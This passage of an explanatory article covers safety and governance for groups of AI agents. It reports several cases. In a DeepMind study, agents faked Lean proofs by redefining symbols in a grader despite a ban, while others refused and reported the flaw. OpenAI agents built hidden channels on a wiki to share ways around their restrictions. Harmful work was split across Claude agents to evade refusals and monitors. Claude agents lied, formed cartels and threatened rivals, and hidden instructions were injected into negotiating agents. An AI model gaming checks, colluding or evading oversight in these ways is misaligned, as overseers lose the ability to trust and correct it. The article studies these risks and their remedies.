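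Refusals don't carry over to groups either, as the GTG-1002 hackers showed by dividing harmful work among Claude agents. Anderson adds that, to his knowledge, all current monitoring methods examine one agent's record at a time. He cites research by Makins and colleagues in which such monitoring missed harm divided among agents.

### Cheating and whistleblowing among 100 agents

In September 2026, six Google DeepMind researchers published *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*. They wanted to see how 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro would collaborate on mathematics, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. The agents had to prove 71 conjectures in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. They could post on a public board, send private messages and read a shared library,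 to which the system added every accepted proof. They were told not to cheat and that cheating would earn them no credit.

The agents solved 37 problems in the first 57 minutes. Then one called prover-theta found that the grader did not stop agents from redefining the symbols in a conjecture. An agent could therefore make a hard problem trivially true without changing its text. Other agents found the fake proofs in the library and copied the method. Within 27 minutes, the group had "solved" the remaining 34 problems.

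Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, reports how the researchers classified the agents.

| Group | Share | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9% | Ignored the ban and used the flaw |
| Converts | 5% | Hesitated at first, then cheated |
| Whistleblowers | 24% | Refused to cheat, and warned others, complained or boycotted |
| Unaware | 62% | Never noticed the flaw |

The headline figure of 14% understates how tempting the flaw was, because most agents never faced a choice. Of the 38 that did, 14 cheated and 24 refused. The table can also be read as showing that 29 agents held back at first and five of them later cheated.

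The converts had practical reasons to cheat. They saw the grader accept fake proofs and concluded that the threat in their instructions was a bluff. A problem also closed for good once the grader accepted a proof, so an honest agent could lose hours of potential work to a cheat that took seconds. One convert told itself to cheat faster before the problems ran out.

The whistleblowers protested in several ways. Prover-beta told three other agents privately that the fake proofs contained no mathematics, and announced in its journal that it would prove nothing more until the contest was honest again. Prover-rho confirmed the flaw on its own machine, chose not to use it, warned everyone on the public board, reported the bug and quit. Several agents, including some that had cheated, proposed repairs to the grader.

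None of this stopped the cheating. The agents could send complaints to the organisers, but nobody read them until after the run. The agents also had no way to dispute a proof, remove it from the library or punish the agent that submitted it.

These agents behaved very differently from the roughly 700 that attacked Hugging Face, none of which alerted a human. Unlike the attackers, they ran on another company's model, had an explicit rule against cheating and had somewhere to send a complaint. Any of these differences could explain their behavior. Giving the OpenAI models a working complaints channel would be an easy way to test the last one.

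The Next Web reports that the behaviour appeared again in independent runs, so it wasn't a fluke. The exact shares are less certain, because all 100 agents ran on one model and could read each other's posts, so they hardly made 100 separate decisions. With a different model, there might be no whistleblowers, or a large majority of the agents might become whistleblowers. Closing each problem after one success also rewarded haste. At least one agent, prover-phi, guessed that the problems were a test of whether it would cheat, which may have encouraged it to behave well.

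### Monitored channels or isolation

Isolating the agents would have slowed the cheating, because each would have had to find the flaw by itself. But agents that try to communicate often find a way, as OpenAI's did with the company's software store. Clark describes a similar case from mid-June 2026. Agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's were only meant to read web pages while looking things up for a task, but they found a way to write to an obscure German wiki. They left about 18,000 posts there, asking for answers, pooling results and sharing ways around their restrictions.

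The DeepMind researchers argue that denying agents a legitimate channel encourages them to build a hidden one, The Indian Express reports. They recommend giving agents attractive channels that people can monitor. Their experiment partly supports this. The library that spread the fake proofs also let the whistleblowers discover them, and researchers could later reconstruct what had happened.

However, the experiment doesn't show that an official channel keeps agents from using hidden ones. OpenAI's experience suggests the opposite, since the company attributes its agents' improvised channels to training with an official one. Someone also has to read the messages. The Hugging Face attackers exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. At 30 seconds each, one person would need almost 15 working weeks to read them, so AI systems would have to do most of the reading, and AI judges have biases.

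Other proposals control what passes between agents and the outside world. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) recommends markets for agents in which every connection to the outside goes through a gate that people define and monitor. A person would approve important outputs, such as payments, before they took effect. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that every connection that makes agents valuable, by letting them affect the real world, can also let something dangerous out. A capable group of agents could also send its human reviewers more requests than they could check. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) suggests varying the restrictions by sector, so that agents for high-risk work would first have to pass tests in a fully sealed environment.

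Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, propose that online services give AI agents a separate entrance, as some hospitals have separate networks for different kinds of medical data. If a harmful message began spreading among agents, a shop could close the agents' entrance and keep serving people. This helps only if most agents use that entrance. Chan and colleagues suggest making it faster and simpler than the human one, and doing so soon, because agents will need it less as they get better at using ordinary websites.

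Isolation still makes sense for a test in which agents have no reason to communicate, provided the testers confirm that the agents are actually isolated. For agents that have to deal with one another, the evidence favours providing channels that people can inspect, mainly because the agents otherwise seem to end up using hidden ones.

### Identity and records

Reading a message is of limited use if nobody knows whose agent sent it. Chan and colleagues compare agent IDs to car licence plates, which let the authorities find a driver without revealing the driver's identity to everyone on the road. A service would first verify the identity of a person or company, then link it to a particular instance of an agent. Others could check the agent's ID, while a trusted intermediary could hold the name of the person or company and release it only when necessary, for example in a court case.

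The ID should also link an agent to any subagents it creates. Suppose Ben's shopping assistant starts 20 subagents that pose as unrelated customers and praise his shop. Readers would see 20 separate opinions, but linked IDs would let the site tell that they all come from Ben. The AISI agent that invented several people to pressure a software maintainer relied on the lack of such a check.

According to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*, the US government ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. Anthropic couldn't verify users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone for 18 days. A rule about who may run an agent would have the same problem if services couldn't tell who was running it.

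An ID shows who is answerable for an agent but not whether the agent is safe. Chan and colleagues therefore discuss certificates that make claims about an agent, such as which tools it can use or how closely a person supervises it. Similar certificates for websites have been unreliable. TrustARC sold privacy certificates but often failed to check the sites' policies, and a 2009 study found that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one. This may be because sites with more to hide had more to gain from being certified.

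IDs also create risks for honest users. Thieves can steal them, attackers can use them to pick out valuable targets, and people lose some of the anonymity that protects whistleblowers. An ID also works only where a service requires it. Hugging Face could have traced the July attack to OpenAI much sooner if the agents had carried IDs, but agents that break in with stolen passwords won't show them. A service would have to turn away every agent without an ID, which requires telling agents from people.

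Tomašev and colleagues would add a record of each agent's actions that nobody can alter without being detected. Each entry would include a short code computed from the previous entry, so if someone changed an old entry, the code in the next one would no longer match. This protects entries after an agent has written them, but doesn't make them true. For example, the record would have preserved the actions that OpenAI's agents faked in July. The software that runs the agent's commands should therefore keep the record instead of the agent.

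### Reputation and graduated penalties

The DeepMind whistleblowers could identify cheats but do nothing about them. The researchers suggest a remedy based on the work of Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who studied how communities manage shared resources such as fisheries and pastures. She found that members of successful communities often make their own rules, monitor one another and use graduated sanctions, which start small and grow with repeated offences.

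For the proof library, such a system might let any agent challenge a proof, and the challenged proof would be frozen until a checker had looked at it. An agent would lose credit for the problem the first time it submitted a fake proof. It might lose the right to submit proofs after a second fake and be removed from the group after a third.

A light first penalty makes sense when the checker makes mistakes. Suppose it catches a cheat 10% of the time and wrongly accuses an honest agent 1% of the time. Over 20 tasks, an honest agent has an 18% chance of at least one accusation, so expelling agents after one accusation would remove many honest ones. If the heavy penalty is saved for a second accusation, only 1.7% of honest agents would receive it, compared with 61% of agents that cheat every time. These figures assume the checker's mistakes are independent. If it always misreads a certain style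 of proof, an honest agent with that style will collect accusations quickly, which is one reason to use a second checker built on a different model.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest that agents also put down a deposit before high-stakes work. If an independent AI overseer found that an agent had acted maliciously or negligently, the money would go to the injured party or an insurance pool. The deposit has to be large when detection is poor. An agent that gains $50 from cheating and gets caught 10% of the time, losing the gain as well, profits on average unless its deposit is at least $450. If the overseer wrongly found against honest agents 1% of the time, a $450 deposit would cost each of them an average of $4.50 per task, and those that earn less than that would leave the market.

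Nobody seems to have tested graduated sanctions on a large group of language-model agents, so the evidence for them comes mostly from human communities. People in a fishing village know one another for decades and can't easily start again under a new name, but an agent can unless its reputation follows its principal. Colluding agents can also vouch for each other, and a majority that benefits from cheating could vote to allow it. Penalties also have to matter to the agents. Several of the Hugging Face attackers volunteered for experiments that would probably end their own runs, so the threat of expulsion might not have deterred them.

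### Speed limits and automatic halts

Penalties come after the offence, which can be too late. The DeepMind library filled with fake proofs in less than half an hour. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want automatic *circuit breakers* like the one that paused trading for five seconds during the 2010 flash crash. Software would monitor for warning signs, such as a sudden rise in dealings between agents or one group taking over most of the computing power. It would first raise charges or slow particular agents down, then, if necessary, pause all nonessential activity until someone has found the cause.

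It is hard to choose what should trigger a circuit breaker. In the DeepMind run, the agents solved a problem every 92 seconds on average before the flaw appeared and every 48 seconds afterwards, so a breaker set to trip when the average rate doubled would have narrowly missed the change. A better trigger would have been based on difficulty as well as speed, because the contest included problems that no mathematician had ever solved, and solutions to several of them within minutes should have raised an alarm.

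Agents may also learn to stay just below a known limit. Tomašev and colleagues suggest keeping the triggers secret and changing them, as auditors do. But then honest agents can't plan around the limit, because they don't know what it is.

A small fee for every interaction would discourage overuse without needing a trigger. Agents in Anthropic's overloaded queue made 2.4 million requests to get 117 jobs accepted. At a hundredth of a cent per request, they would have paid $240, or about $2 per job, while an agent that asked once and waited would have paid almost nothing. A fee only changes the behaviour of agents that treat money as a cost, and it could price out legitimate work that needs many small exchanges.

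Stopping a group is also harder than stopping one agent. Tomašev and colleagues point out that overseers must track every task an agent has passed on, since its subagents may keep running after it stops. Overseers must also clear away what the agents left behind, or a later group may use it, as happened after the Hugging Face attack.

### Testing the whole group

Tests of single agents would have missed most of what happened in the DeepMind run, where nine agents ignored the ban and five followed because of what the others were doing. Huang, Jiang and colleagues likewise argue in *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* that groups of agents fail in ways nobody can trace to individual members. Anderson cites work by Shen and colleagues in which organisations of AI agents often behaved less ethically than the same model did alone.

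Developers rarely publish tests of how AI agents behave in groups. Anderson, writing in August 2026, found only two kinds in the reports that companies issue with new models: some basic tests of group abilities for Claude Opus 5, and the vending-machine contest. The contest has already revealed that Claude had begun lying, forming cartels and threatening rivals. Anthropic traced this behaviour to training in business skills and in resisting hostile agents, and it disappeared when the company left that training out for Opus 4.8.

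Group tests can also find attacks that work only on AI systems. Clubic's *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* describes a competition at MIT with over 180,000 negotiations between agents. One of the most effective agents made its opponents reveal private information by sending messages with hidden instructions that a human negotiator would have ignored.

No tester can try every group, though. Choosing five agents from ten models, with repeats allowed, gives 2,002 combinations, before varying the agents' tools, their instructions or the size of the group. Tests of small groups may also miss problems that appear only in large ones, such as an error that spreads once enough agents read each other's notes. Anthropic observes that agents work well together when one uses another like a tool, but have trouble when they must treat each other as long-lived equals with their own goals. Testers should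 probably start with the second case, using agents that have different principals, no one in charge and several days to interact.

Testing agents in groups is itself dangerous. The attack on Hugging Face began in a test that wasn't even meant to involve a group, so a tester who deliberately puts hundreds of agents together needs to isolate them effectively from the outside world, even if they can talk freely with each other.

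### Liability when many agents cause one harm

Suppose a small company's server can handle 100 requests a second, and three agents, each working for a different principal, each send it 40. The server crashes and the company loses $9,000. Courts often ask whether the harm would have happened without a particular party's actions. Here, removing any one agent would have prevented the crash, so each principal counts as a cause. With four such agents, removing any one would still have left 120 requests a second, which is too many for the server. Each principal could then truthfully say that the server would have crashed without its agent, even though the four agents together caused the crash.

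The law already has ways to handle this problem, which arose in older cases such as separate fires that merged and burned down a house. A court could divide the $9,000 equally, or in proportion to each agent's traffic, which requires reliable records. It could also let the company collect the full amount from one principal, who would then have to recover the other principals' shares from them. This last option protects victims best, but it encourages them to sue whoever has the most money, even if that party contributed little to the harm.

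Tomašev and colleagues suggest borrowing from corporate law, which holds a firm responsible as a single entity instead of sorting out what each employee did. That fits a group of agents that one company runs, but it fits the case of the crashed server poorly. There is no firm to sue in that case, because the agents had different principals and may not have known about one another.

Insurance could pay victims while the principals argued about their shares, and insurers could refuse to cover agents without proper safeguards. But insurers depend on claims being mostly independent. If 1,000 insured agents each have a 1% chance of causing damage in a year, an insurer can expect about ten claims and will almost never see more than 25. If they are all copies that fail together, there is a 1% chance of 1,000 claims at once, and the insurer may be unable to pay. A premium based on the average cost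 would not reflect this risk, because the average is the same in both cases.

Existing rules mostly divide responsibility along the supply chain of a single system. Mayer Brown's *Contracting To Address Agentic AI Governance* (2026) explains that the EU's AI Act and a Colorado law on automated decisions give some duties to developers and others to *deployers*, the organisations that put a system to use. The law firm advises companies to settle the rest by contract, including who is liable for an agent's actions. Such a contract can bind a company and its supplier, but not the owner of the crashed server, who never signed it. Nor can it determine what principals who have never dealt with each other owe one another.

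### Standards and laws in late 2026

China has gone furthest in writing standards specifically for agents that interact. *China unveils national AI agent standards to accelerate interoperable AI ecosystem* (Li, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the country released seven national standards on how agents identify themselves, find one another, work together and call on outside tools. In November, 20 organisations including Huawei, Tencent and Alibaba launched a voluntary pact. Lianhe Zaobao's *华为腾讯等20机构发布AI代理自律公约 防范越权操作等风险* (2026) reports that the pact calls for monitoring, automatic halts when agents behave abnormally, and a clear division of authority and responsibility when different companies' agents work together. These commitments match several of the remedies above, but they rely on the companies to regulate themselves.

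The US standards agency NIST published ten principles for agent identity in October. As Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises them, every agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and easy to revoke, and it should leave a record that it can't alter. The principles are guidance, and NIST acknowledges that current technology doesn't fully meet them. Industry is working on the narrower problem of proving that a person authorised an agent's purchase and set limits on it. In the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), the head of the FIDO Alliance, which develops standards for secure login, calls for a common way to do this.

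Binding law is more uneven across jurisdictions. Biometric Update reports that California and the EU impose binding duties, while the US federal process is voluntary and countries have not decided who should enforce common rules. The UN General Assembly scheduled an informal meeting on the subject for December 15. Most of these rules concern the safety of a model or the permissions of a single agent. Competition law does address dealings between rivals, but it is hard to apply to agents that collude without an agreement.

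Companies are writing their own rules for bargaining between agents. According to Clubic, which cites the *Financial Times*, Anthropic has consulted law firms about how a negotiator can serve a client without crushing the other side, and is preparing norms on when an agent should check with its user and how far it should trust the other agent. The company has also considered having users sign a document stating the agent's task and limits, similar to the mandate that lets one person act for another under French law.

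Rules enforced only when someone complains may not be enough for groups of AI agents. In Anthropic's Project Deal, some employees unknowingly had agents running on a smaller model, Haiku 4.5, while others had Opus 4.5. Opus agents sold the same items for an average of $3.64 more. Yet the two groups rated the fairness of their deals almost identically, at 4.05 and 4.06 out of 7, so the people who did worse apparently didn't notice their disadvantage.
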